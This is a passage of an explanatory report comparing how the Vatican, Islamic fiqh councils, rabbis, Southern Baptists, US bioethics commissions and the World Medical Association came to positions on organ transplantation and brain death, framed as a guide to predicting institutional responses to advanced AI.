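# How long religious bodies, ethics commissions and medical societies took to settle positions on new technologies, and what this predicts for advanced AI

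## The institutions and what counts as a settled position

When a new technology raises a new moral question, many people look for guidance from normative institutions, which are bodies such as churches, fatwa councils, ethics commissions and medical associations whose role includes telling their members or the public what is right or permitted. Since the 1950s these institutions have had to respond to organ transplantation, brain death, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), human cloning and gene editing. They answered some questions within months and took decades to answer others. Their record is some of the better evidence on how they may handle advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed human experts at most intellectual work.

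The same institution can settle one question quickly and another slowly. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Human Cloning* (1997) banned cloning people. The academy's council of Muslim jurists issued it at a session that opened on 28 June 1997, a little over four months after Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly. The same council's resolution on brain death, *Life-Support Equipment* (1986), came in October 1986, eighteen years after a Harvard Medical School committee proposed that doctors treat a patient as dead once the brain has permanently stopped working, even while a ventilator keeps the heart beating.

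The eighteen years overstate how long the International Islamic Fiqh Academy took to decide. Its *History of the Academy* traces its founding to an Islamic summit in 1981, and Grundmann (2004), in *Shari`ah, Brain Death, and Organ Transplantation*, dates the start of its work to 1983. The Academy's *Life-Support Equipment* (1985) records that the jurists first took up brain death in December 1985 and postponed the decision to their next session. They decided it at that session, ten months later. A count of years can therefore mislead unless fixed rules set where it begins and ends.

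### Five technologies and a panel of six

Organ transplantation replaces a failing organ with one from another person. A living donor can spare a kidney, but surgeons can take a heart only from the dead, and the dead donor rule adds that taking it must not cause the death. Ventilators created the problem of brain death, since they can keep the lungs and heart going after the brain has stopped for good. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a womb. This often leaves spare embryos that researchers would like to study. Cloning puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. Scientists could in principle grow the resulting embryo into a child (reproductive cloning) or use it for study or for cells (research cloning). Gene editing changes DNA at chosen places, either in a patient's body cells only (somatic editing) or in a way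 that descendants inherit (heritable editing).

The comparison tracks six institutions from case to case: the Holy See, which governs the Catholic Church; the International Islamic Fiqh Academy; the Chief Rabbinate of Israel; the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States; whichever bioethics commission the US federal government had in office at the time; and the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations. They were chosen mainly because they decide in very different ways. The panel has obvious gaps, since it includes no Hindu, Buddhist or Eastern Orthodox body and three of the six address mainly one country. Neither the Academy nor a federal bioethics commission existed in 1954 or 1968, so neither could have taken a position then. The US Congress set up the first federal commission in 1974.

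### The Vatican

Catholic teaching has grades, which determine how firmly Catholics must hold it. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, the pope, or the bishops together with him, can define a doctrine infallibly, and obstinate denial of a truth they propose as divinely revealed is heresy. They can also teach something definitively because it protects revealed truth, and Catholics must then accept it. A lower grade covers teaching that the pope or the bishops issue without meaning to settle the matter permanently. Catholics owe it a "religious submission of the intellect and will", which falls short of the assent of faith.

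Texts that apply old principles to new medical techniques mostly seem to belong to this lower grade. The Catholic Health Association's *A Closer Look at the Authority of Church Teachings* (2021) places *Samaritanus Bonus*, the Vatican's text on care for the dying, mainly in that grade, but ranks the teaching that euthanasia is wrong a grade higher.

A document's form is separate from its grade, though the two are related. An address is a speech, often to visitors such as a medical congress. An instruction comes from a Vatican department with the pope's approval and explains how to apply weightier texts. An encyclical is a letter from the pope to all the bishops, and the Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight* of papal documents describes encyclicals as having significant doctrinal weight. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks encyclicals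 near the top of its list and addresses at the bottom. It also quotes the Second Vatican Council's advice to judge a pope's intention by the character of the document, how often he repeats a doctrine and his manner of speaking. An address can therefore matter a good deal. Pius XII and John Paul II both used speeches to medical audiences to answer questions about transplantation. A remark to journalists on an aeroplane, such as Pope Francis's on condoms during the 2016 Zika outbreak, has no such standing.

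*Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the role of theologians, shows how the Vatican usually approves a doctrinal document. The members of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the department then responsible for doctrine, adopted it at a plenary meeting. John Paul II approved it in an audience with the department's head, Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, and ordered its publication. Under the instruction, texts that the pope expressly approves in this way share in his ordinary teaching authority.

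In it, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith also conceded that bishops and their advisers have not always seen the whole complexity of a question at once, and that some past judgments combined sound assertions with doubtful ones that only time could separate. The Vatican therefore expects that some of its early answers on practical questions will later need the same separation.

### Muftis and fatwa councils

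A fatwa is an answer to a question about Islamic law, given by a jurist called a mufti. A single mufti can answer as soon as somebody asks. In *Jurisprudence of Human Cloning*, the Shia jurist Al-Hakeem answered questions that Muslims in Britain had sent during the press debate. He held that human cloning was permissible in itself as long as no unlawful act accompanied it, the opposite of the Academy's conclusion. Some states run their own fatwa offices. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, lists Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which dates from 1895, among the earliest modern ones.

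Fatwa councils exist largely to reduce this scatter through collective reasoning. Under the statute of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, each member state of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, an association of mostly Muslim-majority states, nominates one jurist, and scholars from elsewhere may hold up to a third of the seats. The council meets once a year, and a quarter of its members can call an extraordinary session on an urgent matter. The secretariat draws up the agenda, and jurists and outside specialists write research papers. Doctors and scientists may speak but cannot vote. The chairman names a drafting committee from the jurists. Resolutions pass by a majority of those voting, and the chairman breaks ties.

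Much of the work happens before the session opens. Two weeks before the cloning vote, jurists and scientists met in Casablanca at a symposium that a Kuwaiti medical organisation had arranged with the Academy. Ghaly (2010), in *Human Cloning Through the Eyes Of Muslim Scholars*, aptly calls such bodies "religioscientific institutions". The jurists can also review their earlier resolutions, as they did in the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Human Genome and Future Bioengineering* (2019).

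Muslim governments and hospitals are not obliged to follow the Academy's decisions, which Grundmann describes as non-binding recommendations without sanctions. The decisions gain force when other jurists adopt them. Jordan's Iftaa' Board adopted the Academy's brain death resolution in 1988 and later reaffirmed it. When a believer asked the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America (AMJA) about cloning, it replied with the Academy's text.

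### Rabbis

Judaism has no pope or council whose rulings bind all Jews. An observant Jew with a hard question takes it to a rabbi, who reasons from the Talmud and later authorities. A written answer is called a responsum, and *An explanation and analysis of how world religions formulate their ethical decisions* compares later rabbis' use of responsa to lawyers' use of precedent. Authority rests with learned individuals, and disputes about what one of them believed can continue after his death. In *Done With Brain Death*, Berman relied partly on recorded testimony from relatives and associates to argue that Rabbi Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, had accepted brain-stem death. Berman directs a society that promotes organ donation among Jews, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The need for such testimony is a good reason to count only published texts.

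The Chief Rabbinate is the closest thing Israel has to an official rabbinical voice. Israel's *Chief Rabbinate of Israel Law* (1980) tasks the Rabbinate's council with giving responsa to people who seek its advice, and sets no timetable. The council has sixteen members: two chief rabbis, one Ashkenazi and one Sephardi (the two main Jewish traditions of rite and descent), four city rabbis, and ten others. An assembly of eighty rabbis and seventy public representatives elects the chief rabbis and the ten others. A chief rabbi serves ten years and cannot stand for the next term.

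American Conservative Judaism, a movement between Orthodoxy and Reform, can hold several official positions on the same question. The Rabbinical Assembly's Committee on Jewish Law and Standards has twenty-five voting rabbis, and a paper needs only six votes to become an official position. Two contradictory papers can therefore both pass, and a local rabbi may still decide otherwise.

### Southern Baptists

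Southern Baptists take positions by voting on resolutions. Any member in good standing of a participating church may submit up to three drafts a year, between 15 March and 15 May, according to the Southern Baptist Convention's *Submit a Resolution*. A Committee on Resolutions appointed by the Convention's president can merge, reword or drop the drafts, or write its own. Church delegates, called messengers, then vote on the committee's resolutions at the annual meeting. In 2021 the committee received forty drafts and put ten resolutions to the messengers, according to The Baptist Paper's *How SBC resolutions work* (2021).

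The procedure is fast because a resolution has little effect. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolutions* page defines a resolution as "an expression of opinion or concern". The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* states that a resolution is not Southern Baptist policy, because it expresses only the views of the messengers who attended one meeting. Later messengers cannot rescind a resolution, but they can contradict it. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, cites a 2003 resolution that expressed regret for the Convention's 1970s statements on abortion. A later resolution that gives the opposite answer therefore has to count as a change of position, even though the earlier one has not been rescinded.

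### Commissions

The government that appoints an ethics commission sets its question and often its deadline. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, President Bill Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission ninety days to report. In the United States, Congress or the president appoints a panel of doctors, lawyers, scientists, philosophers and theologians for a few years. The members hear testimony, argue over drafts and send a report to the government, which may ignore it.

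Federal ethics commissions are temporary. The first, on research with human subjects, ran from 1974 to 1978, and the President's Commission that took up the definition of death ran from 1980 to 1983. Clinton's commission closed in 2001, George W. Bush's council in 2009 and Barack Obama's commission in 2017. Neither Donald Trump in his first term nor Joe Biden appointed a successor, so there was no such commission when ChatGPT came out. Because a closed commission cannot revise its answer, this report counts the answer as standing until a later federal commission answers the same question differently.

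An expert committee that has no deadline and does not vote may never reach a position. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, thirty-six independent experts who work in two-year programmes, considered whether the world needed a treaty against reproductive cloning. Its working group recommended a treaty in 2008, only more dialogue in 2009, and a treaty again in 2010. In 2011 some members wanted to vote on the group's statement, but the chair objected because the committee had always worked by consensus, and the committee adopted nothing.

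### The World Medical Association

*WMA Procedures and Operating Policies* (2024) sets out how the World Medical Association (WMA) adopts a position. A national medical association, the individual associate members or one of the WMA's standing committees proposes a text. The secretariat checks that it contains a preamble, a position with arguments and rebuttals, and recommendations. Ethical matters go to the Medical Ethics Committee, which meets at least twice a year. The committee may send the draft to all the national associations, and a rapporteur then rewrites it in response to their comments. The text then goes to the Council and finally to the General Assembly. While a draft is under consideration, nobody may submit a competing draft on the same topic.

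Declarations and statements are meant to set out lasting principles, while a resolution responds to a specific and usually urgent situation. If the matter can't wait for the General Assembly, the Council can issue a resolution by itself, provided that it builds on earlier WMA policy or action. The Council must then forward the resolution to the next General Assembly.

The World Medical Association must review each declaration and statement at least every ten years and each resolution at least every five. It can reaffirm a text with minor edits, send it for major revision, or rescind and archive it.

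### When the clock starts

A trigger event is the public event that made a moral question practical, and each waiting time runs from it. The triggers are:

- **Organ transplantation:** December 1954, when surgeons in Boston carried out the first successful kidney transplant, between identical twins.
- **Brain death:** August 1968, when the Harvard committee published its report.
- **IVF:** 25 July 1978, the birth in England of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. The Egyptian fertility doctors Serour, Aboulghar and Mansour (1996), in *Ethical Guidelines for Human Reproduction Research in the Muslim World*, date the great public interest in assisted conception from that month.
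- **Human cloning:** 24 February 1997, the announcement of Dolly, who had been born the previous July.
- **Gene editing:** April 2015, when a team in China published the first experiment in editing human embryos.
- **AI:** November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Other starting dates would be defensible, and they would change the results. Counting from the first heart transplant, in December 1967, would shorten every wait on transplantation that ended after that date by thirteen years. The count for heritable editing could start in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of children whose genomes he had edited. The AI date is the weakest of the six, because ChatGPT in 2022 was far from matching experts at most intellectual work. But that is when ordinary members of churches and medical associations began asking their leaders about AI, and the other five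 dates reflect the same kind of pressure.

Sometimes an institution takes a position before the trigger. The Vatican's 1987 instruction *Donum Vitae* rejected human cloning ten years before Dolly. Such a position counts as a waiting time of zero, because the waiting time measures how long people who needed an answer went without one, and Catholics already had one in 1997. A negative number would measure how long the science took to reach the point the institution had already addressed. It would also distort any average, since an institution ten years early would cancel out one ten years late. The early text must still answer the same question, so a general warning against tampering with life does not qualify.

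### First, settled and reopened positions

A first position is an institution's first formal, citable answer to a specific question. Interviews and private opinions don't count because they aren't formal, and a decision to study the matter further doesn't count because it isn't an answer. This report therefore dates the Academy's first position on brain death to 1986, not 1985. A temporary answer still counts. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on Cloning* (1997) qualifies because it gave doctors guidance at the time, asking researchers to abstain voluntarily from cloning people until others had fully considered the issues.

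A position counts as settled if it has stood for ten years without material change, and its date is the day the institution issued it. The WMA's cloning resolution never qualified, because the General Assembly rescinded it in 2005, eight years after the Council adopted it. Ten years is a round number, but the institutions' review cycles and terms of office give it some justification. A WMA declaration that lasts that long should have come through at least one formal review, and a ruling of the Chief Rabbinate will have outlasted the term of the chief rabbis who issued it.

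Under this rule, nobody can tell that a position has settled until ten years after the institution adopts it, so no position adopted since ChatGPT's release can qualify before late 2032. Statisticians call institutions in that situation censored cases, because observation ended before they settled and only a minimum waiting time is known. The rule also does not distinguish conviction from neglect. A forgotten Southern Baptist resolution stands just as long as one that pastors still quote, so a settled position shows only that the institution has not formally changed it.

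A reopened position is a settled position that the institution, or the body that wrote the underlying rule, has formally put back under review. In an example from outside the panel, members of the Rabbinical Council of America, an association of Orthodox rabbis, voted in 1991 to accept brain-stem death. More than a decade later, Berman reported that the association was reviewing that position, although by his account no new medical information had surfaced. A decision to send the text for major revision counts as reopening, but a scheduled review that ends in reaffirmation does not, because otherwise every long-lived WMA policy would reopen once a decade.

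### Several questions inside one technology

An institution can settle some questions about IVF while leaving others open, so there is no single date on which it settled its position on IVF. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Test-Tube Babies (In Vitro Fertilization)* (1986) covers seven methods of assisted conception. It allows two, in case of necessity, in which the egg, sperm and womb all belong to one married couple. It prohibits the other five, which all involve someone besides the couple: an egg donor, a sperm donor, a volunteer who carries the pregnancy, or another wife of the same husband. The resolution does not address research on embryos.

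Timing IVF as a single issue would record all three questions as settled in October 1986, although the question of embryo research remained open. Timing each question separately matters just as much when an institution gives the same answer to all of them, because it may agree with other institutions on one question and disagree on the next.

The other technologies also raise separate questions. Whether doctors may switch off a ventilator is a different question from whether they may declare the patient dead, and somatic editing raises few of the objections that heritable editing does. When institutions tie two questions together, disagreement over the harder one can delay agreement on the easier one. According to Langlois, most governments at the United Nations opposed reproductive cloning, but they spent four years from 2001 on a treaty against it and failed because they could not agree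 about research cloning.

### Consensus and stable disagreement

The panel has reached consensus when at least four of its six institutions give the same answer to the same question, even if their reasons differ. Silent institutions do not count towards the four, so there is no consensus if three agree and three are silent. Consensus can form from institutions' first positions, before it is clear whether those positions will last.

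Stable disagreement occurs when institutions each hold a settled position and the positions differ. Outsiders may mistake it for indecision, but the deliberation is over, and more time will not by itself produce agreement. Brain death has divided both Muslim and Jewish authorities in this way. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted the irreversible end of all brain activity as death. A year later, according to Grundmann, the academy of the Muslim World League declined to equate it with the death of the heart. *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life*, an article from January 2026, reports that rabbis are still divided. Israel's parliament did not wait for them to agree. Its 2008 law recognises brain death and accommodates families who hold that a person lives until the heart stops.

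## Organ transplantation

On 23 December 1954, Joseph Murray and his colleagues at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston transplanted a healthy kidney from Ronald Herrick into his identical twin, Richard, who was dying of kidney disease. Richard lived for another eight years, because twins with the same genes do not reject each other's organs. Ronald took on the risks of major surgery with no medical benefit to himself. This was the first moral obstacle to transplantation, because doctors had always justified operating on people by the good it did them.

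American judges kept the old rule but stretched it by counting emotional benefit to the donor. In 1957 the Boston surgeons asked a Massachusetts court whether they could take kidneys from healthy twins who were still legally minors. The court agreed, reasoning that the healthy twin would also benefit from the operation because his brother's death would cause him serious emotional harm. That reasoning is of little use when the donor is a cousin or a stranger.

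### The principle of totality

Catholic moralists had a more exact version of the same rule, the principle of totality. A part of the body exists for the sake of the whole, so a person may sacrifice a part only when their own body requires it. Thomas Aquinas had allowed surgeons to cut off a diseased limb on this ground, and Pius XI restated the limit in a 1930 encyclical. Under this principle, a surgeon may remove a diseased kidney but may not take a healthy one for somebody else.

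Some theologians tried to extend the idea of the whole beyond one person's body. The American priest Bert Cunningham argued in 1944 that people are in a sense parts of one another, so a person could give up an organ for a neighbour much as for himself. Pius XII (1956), in *Discours du Pape Pie XII*, a speech to Italian cornea donors and a union of the blind, rejected an argument of this type. He replied that humanity is a whole only in what people do together, and that nobody is physically part of anybody else. He worried that "society" or the state could use the argument to claim a man's kidney, on the grounds that he belonged to humanity as a hand belongs to a body.

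This protected people from compulsory donation, but it left voluntary donors without a justification. Gerald Kelly, an American Jesuit, offered one at about the same time. He argued that love of neighbour could justify giving up part of one's body, just as Christians had long admired people who risked their lives nursing the sick. On this view the donor doesn't have to benefit, so the question is how much he may lose. Later moralists mostly answered that he may lose a part of his body but not a function. He could therefore give one kidney if the other was healthy, but not both corneas, because he would go blind.

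### The Holy See from 1956 to 2000

Pius XII's speech followed a donation that had moved Italy. The priest Carlo Gnocchi had asked for his corneas to go to blind children after his death, and in March 1956 the New Zealand Press Association's *Corneas From Eyes Of Dead Priest* reported that a surgeon in Milan had grafted them into two children maimed in the war. The pope had no objection to such grafts. He reasoned that a corpse no longer has rights and that its eyes no longer serve it. But he held that it keeps something of the person's dignity, so doctors should normally have the relatives' agreement, and nobody should present donation as a duty.

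The Holy See first took a position on donation from the dead in Pius XII's speech of 14 May 1956, seventeen months after the Boston operation. In September 1954, before the operation, he had told a medical congress that doctors could not treat a corpse as they liked and that public authorities should make rules, but he did not say whether Catholics could donate.

In 1956 he also expressly declined to discuss living donors. The American bishops accepted them in their 1971 directives for Catholic hospitals, provided the donor kept the "functional integrity" of the body. A papal answer came by 1991 at the latest, when John Paul II praised the decision "to offer without reward a part of one's own body" in a speech to the Society for Organ Sharing (*Address of His Holiness John Paul II*, 1991). The Vatican's *Catechism* of 1992 required that the donor's risks be proportionate to the good sought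 for the recipient. The Holy See therefore took up to thirty-six years to formally answer the question that the Herrick twins had raised.

John Paul II (2000) brought the whole teaching together in *Address of the Holy Father John Paul II*, delivered to the Transplantation Society on 29 August 2000. He called donation an act of love that had to be free and informed. He upheld the dead donor rule and accepted the brain-based test of death if doctors applied it rigorously. He said hospitals should choose recipients on immunological and clinical grounds, never by race, religion or usefulness to society. The Los Angeles Times' *Pope Backs Organ Donation but Not Cell Cloning* reported that the speech ratified earlier Vatican views. That is accurate for donation but less so for payment, on which Pius XII had been more lenient. In March 2026, Leo XIV (2026) traced the teaching back to Pius XII and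 reaffirmed it in *Audience with participants in the Meeting organized by the National Transplant Centre*.

### Muslim jurists

Muslim authorities also began with corneas. In 1959 a charity for the blind asked Egypt's grand mufti, Hassan Ma'mun, whether it could found an eye bank, and he approved. Chamsi-Pasha, Chamsi-Pasha and Albar (2020), in *Organ Donation and Transplantation*, list the rulings that followed. Ma'mun's successor extended the permission to other organs in 1966, and gatherings of scholars in Malaysia and Algiers accepted transplantation in 1969 and 1972. Saudi Arabia's senior scholars allowed corneal grafts in 1978 and accepted donation by the living and the dead in 1982, though only by majority vote.

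The big international councils ruled later, partly because they were new and partly because the question had not yet been urgent. Grundmann points to better drugs against rejection and to a steep rise in fatal accidents in the Gulf states, where intensive care units began to receive many potential donors. The Muslim World League's academy in Mecca accepted donation from the dead in 1985. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *A Human receiving the Organs of another Human, Dead or Alive* followed in February 1988, thirty-three years after the Boston operation. Its council allowed donation from the dead if the deceased or the heirs had authorised it and the organ would save a life or restore a basic function.

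The resolution is less clear about living donors than its reputation suggests. The jurists expressly allowed people to give parts that renew themselves, such as blood and skin. They forbade taking an organ that the donor needs to live, or one whose loss would end a basic function. They postponed a decision on organs whose loss would impair only part of a function. A spare kidney arguably belongs in that last group, in which case the Academy had still not ruled on the 1954 operation. Ali (2019), in *Our Bodies Belong to God, So What?*, nevertheless counts the Academy among the bodies that accept living donors, which seems to be the usual reading.

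The best-known argument against donation came from the Egyptian television preacher Muhammad al-Sha'rawi, who said that people do not own their bodies and so cannot give parts of them away. Supporters agree that the body belongs to God but see people as its trustees, who may use it as God allows. Chamsi-Pasha and colleagues add that saving a life outweighs any harm the operation does to a corpse. Opponents also cite a saying of the Prophet that breaking a dead person's bone is like breaking it in life. Supporters answer that the saying condemns mutilation, not surgery to save a life.

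The most durable refusal came from South Asia. Maravia (2026), in *Beyond Mufti Shafi's Fatwa*, reports that Muhammad Shafi, the grand mufti of Pakistan, prohibited organ donation in 1967 because it mutilated the body, delayed burial and would feed a criminal trade like the one in human bones in Calcutta. Ali points out that Shafi weakened his case by accepting blood transfusion, which also takes something from one body for another. Shafi's son Taqi Usmani, also a leading jurist, suspended judgement but let patients rely on the permissive rulings. India's fiqh academy ruled in 1989 that only living people could donate, while Ahmad Fahmi Abu Sunna, a jurist on the Mecca council, allowed donation only from the dead.

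Miller, Khan and Vahedian-Azimi (2020), in *Clarification on Islamic Jurisprudence and Transplantation*, found that 36 of 42 fatwas permitted transplantation, with or without conditions. The count is rough (it lists a thirteenth-century jurist under 1978), and it gives every fatwa equal weight, regardless of how many people follow it. A British mufti interviewed by Ali and quoted by Maravia said the Academy could say whatever it wanted, but the subcontinent would go with Taqi Usmani. Maravia's own thirty interviews, mostly with British imams and scholars, suggest that many British South Asian Muslims still believe donation is forbidden.

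### Rabbis and Southern Baptists

Rabbis considering organ donation could draw on a sixteenth-century ruling by David ibn Zimra, a rabbi in Egypt, on whether a man must give up a limb to save another person's life. He answered that doing so would be pious but not obligatory, and that a man who endangered his own life to do it would be a "pious fool". Modern authorities such as Moshe Feinstein and Ovadia Yosef used similar reasoning to conclude that a healthy person may donate a kidney but is not required to.

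Jewish law prohibits disfiguring a corpse, delaying its burial and benefiting from it. All three prohibitions apply to taking organs from the dead, but the duty to save life overrides them. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Prague, limited this exception to cases where a particular patient is waiting, which makes organ banks harder to justify than direct transplants. Corneal transplants needed a further argument because blindness does not usually kill. Isser Yehuda Unterman, later a chief rabbi of Israel, argued in the 1950s that a graft comes back to life in the recipient and so stops being part of a corpse.

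These were individual opinions. The Chief Rabbinate's earliest known formal position dates from November 1986, almost thirty-two years after the Boston operation, when its council approved heart transplants in Jerusalem under conditions on how doctors established the donor's death. Conservative Judaism went further in 1996, when its law committee called donation after death a "commanded obligation", according to Gellman's *Myths about organ donation*.

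The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution on Human Organ Donations*, which messengers adopted in June 1988, describes donation as a matter of personal conscience, encourages doctors to ask for organs, and recognises donor cards and the right of next of kin to decide. The messengers added that nothing in it condoned euthanasia, abortion or taking tissue from fetuses. Gellman also cites its statement that resurrection "does not depend on body wholeness", which answers a common worry among believers.

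The World Medical Association issued a declaration on human organ transplantation in October 1987. So four of the panel's six bodies took their first formal positions on donation from the dead within a twenty-month period, and the panel reached consensus when the Academy voted in February 1988. A shortage of organs probably explains the timing. Ciclosporin, a drug that greatly reduced rejection, came into general use in the early 1980s, and hospitals soon had more patients than organs. The preamble to the Southern Baptist resolution, reprinted in The Alabama Baptist's *SBC Resolution of Human Organ Donations*, opens with the shortage.

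The sixth body, a US federal bioethics commission, appears to have taken no formal position on organ donation, although George W. Bush's council spent several meetings on organ shortages and markets.

### The heart transplants and the pause

Christiaan Barnard's first heart transplant, in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, led surgeons around the world to do about a hundred in 1968. Barnard's first patient lived eighteen days, and most of those who followed died within weeks or months, because the drugs that held off rejection also left them open to infection. By 1970 the yearly number had fallen below twenty. The sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey later called this a clinical moratorium. Most surgeons stopped because their patients were dying, not because any legislature required it. Norman Shumway's team at Stanford and a few others kept working on rejection until the results justified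 doing the operation more widely again.

Feinstein had condemned heart transplants in 1968 as a double murder, of the donor and of the recipient. The charge of murdering the recipient lost most of its force once better drugs allowed recipients to live for years. The drugs did not resolve the charge of murdering the donor, which depended on when a donor is dead.

American lawyers moved faster than either group. In July 1968 the national body that drafts model laws for the states approved the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, and every state had adopted a version by 1973. It let any competent adult sign a card donating organs after death, and let relatives decide if the deceased had left no instructions. The Act was based on the assumption that donation was good.

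### Jehovah's Witnesses

The Jehovah's Witnesses are the clearest case of a religious body changing its position on transplants, though the movement and its critics disagree about what changed. According to AJWRB (2025), a group that campaigns against the movement's ban on blood transfusions, its official magazine, *The Watchtower*, raised no objection to transplants in August 1961. On 15 November 1967, less than three weeks before Barnard's operation, the magazine described people who accept transplants as living off the flesh of another human. *Blood Part 04*, a page on a critics' forum, quotes the passage, which also calls the practice "cannibalistic" and says God had not permitted it.

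AJWRB's *Organ Transplants* describes this as a thirteen-year ban, during which faithful members refused kidneys, hearts and corneas. The blog Defending Jehovah's Witnesses (2013) insists that the movement never prohibited transplants, left the choice to individuals and did not threaten anyone with expulsion. Both accounts are partisan, but they can be reconciled. The blog concedes the comparison with cannibalism, and members who read in the movement's own magazine that God had not permitted transplants would hardly have needed a threat of expulsion to refuse them. The movement's position can fairly be called a moral condemnation, but there is no evidence of a formal penalty.

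The Watchtower's *Questions From Readers* (15 March 1980) settled the Jehovah's Witnesses' position on transplants. A reader had asked whether a congregation should act against a member who accepted a cornea or kidney, which suggests that Witnesses were unsure. It answered that each Witness should decide by conscience and would not be disciplined. The policy still stands, but surgeons must first drain the organ of blood, according to LifeCenter Northwest's *Organ, Eye and Tissue Donation*.

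The movement dropped its 1967 condemnation after more than twelve years. By then the condemnation was a settled position under the ten-year rule, which complicates any measure of how long positions last.

### Japan

On 8 August 1968, three days after the Harvard committee published its report on brain death, the surgeon Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant, in Sapporo. The donor was a young man who had drowned. The recipient, aged eighteen, lived for 83 days. Other doctors then questioned whether the donor had been dead and whether the recipient had needed a new heart, since Wada's own team had made both judgments. Citizens filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1970 for lack of evidence, so it never went to trial.

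Japanese surgeons did no further heart transplants for thirty years. A 1979 law on corneas and kidneys covered only donors whose hearts had stopped. In 1992 a government commission recommended accepting brain death, with some members dissenting, and Parliament passed the Organ Transplant Law in June 1997. It was among the strictest in the world. Donors had to have agreed in writing to both the diagnosis of brain death and the removal of their organs, and their families could still refuse. Surgeons performed the first heart transplant under the law in February 1999. Fewer than a hundred brain-dead people became donors before 2010, when a revision took effect that let families consent if the dead person had left no instructions.

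Japan had no comparable dispute over living donors. Its surgeons became world leaders in transplanting parts of livers between relatives while they still could not transplant hearts. The obstacle to heart transplants was distrust of doctors who pronounced donors dead, and the Wada case had given people a concrete reason for that distrust.

Saudi Arabia also took decades to pass an organ donation law after its scholars gave permission in a 1982 fatwa. In a 2016 debate, members of the Shura Council, the kingdom's advisory assembly, rejected an organ donation bill (MEMRI, 2016). The law came only in April 2021, according to Saudipedia's *Human Organ Donation Law in Saudi Arabia*.

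### Payment and consent

Positions on organ donation settled early. Authorities who accepted it in the 1950s and 1960s mostly did not reverse themselves, even where formal texts took decades. Rules on payment came later. In 1956 Pius XII considered it an open question whether donors should refuse all compensation. He said payment could lead to grave abuses but that it would go too far to call every payment immoral, and he compared the case to blood donation. The American model law of 1968 did not mention the sale of organs.

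Before ciclosporin, transplanted kidneys from strangers often failed, so there was little market for them. In 1983 Barry Jacobs, a Virginia doctor who had lost his licence, proposed a business that would buy kidneys from poor people, many of them abroad, and broker them to American patients. Congress responded in October 1984 with the National Organ Transplant Act, which made buying or selling an organ for transplant a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but let donors recover travel costs and lost wages.

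The World Medical Association condemned the trade in organs in October 1985, two years before its general declaration on transplantation. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled in 1988 that nobody may sell an organ under any circumstances, but left open whether a recipient could offer a voluntary reward. By 2000 John Paul II was calling any procedure that treats organs as items of trade morally unacceptable, because it uses the body as an object. No formal positions on organ sales can be found for the other half of the panel, so by this report's count there is no consensus, although almost every country bans such sales. In 1991 the World Health Organization's member states endorsed guiding principles against commerce in organs. The principles as revised in 2010 allow repayment of a donor's verifiable expenses and lost income.

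Iran is the exception, with a regulated scheme that has paid living donors for kidneys since 1988. Iranian transplant doctors reported that the scheme had cleared the waiting list by 1999. Critics dispute that claim and note that most of the sellers are poor. Defenders of payment reply that a ban does not make donors any less poor and leaves patients on dialysis.

Consent systems are still in dispute. The American model requires consent from either the donor or the family. Spain and France passed opt-out laws in the 1970s, under which doctors may presume consent unless the person objected. England adopted a similar law in May 2020. The Academy's 1988 resolution fits badly with presumed consent, because it asks for actual authorisation by the deceased, the heirs or, for unidentified bodies, the authorities. Chamsi-Pasha and colleagues deny that failing to opt out amounts to consent. A few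 months before the English law took effect, Wifaqul Ulama, a British association of Muslim scholars, issued a statement against it.

Butt (2022), in *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*, describes how one British mufti came to take a position. He had trained at a seminary in Karachi whose standard reply was that jurists disagreed and patients could follow either view. He gave the same reply for about 22 years, even to a relative who needed a heart. When England was about to presume consent to organ donation, he thought British scholars could no longer remain uncommitted. His 2019 fatwa permits donation only after the donor's circulation has stopped and cannot be restarted, which rules out the way British hospitals usually obtain hearts.

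## Brain death

The British mufti's condition excludes any donor whose heart is still beating, and until the mid-2010s almost every transplanted heart came from such a donor. These donors exist only because of ventilators. The brain stem drives breathing, so if it fails, the heart soon stops for lack of oxygen without a ventilator. If the heart fails first, the brain dies for lack of blood. Until the 1950s either failure quickly brought on the other, so nobody had to decide which of them was death.

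The heart generates its own beat, so it can keep beating for days, and sometimes much longer, if a ventilator supplies oxygen. The patient is warm and has a pulse, but is permanently unconscious and cannot breathe unaided. In 1959 the Paris neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described twenty-three patients in this condition. They called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, and did not claim that the patients were dead. A vegetative state differs because the brain stem still works and the patient breathes without help.

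### The Harvard committee

In August 1968, a Harvard committee proposed treating this condition as death. Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist, chaired the committee, and its members included a theologian and a historian of science. Under its criteria, the patient does not respond even to pain, does not move, makes no effort to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes, and has no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) helps confirm the diagnosis. The committee said doctors should repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs in patients who recover.

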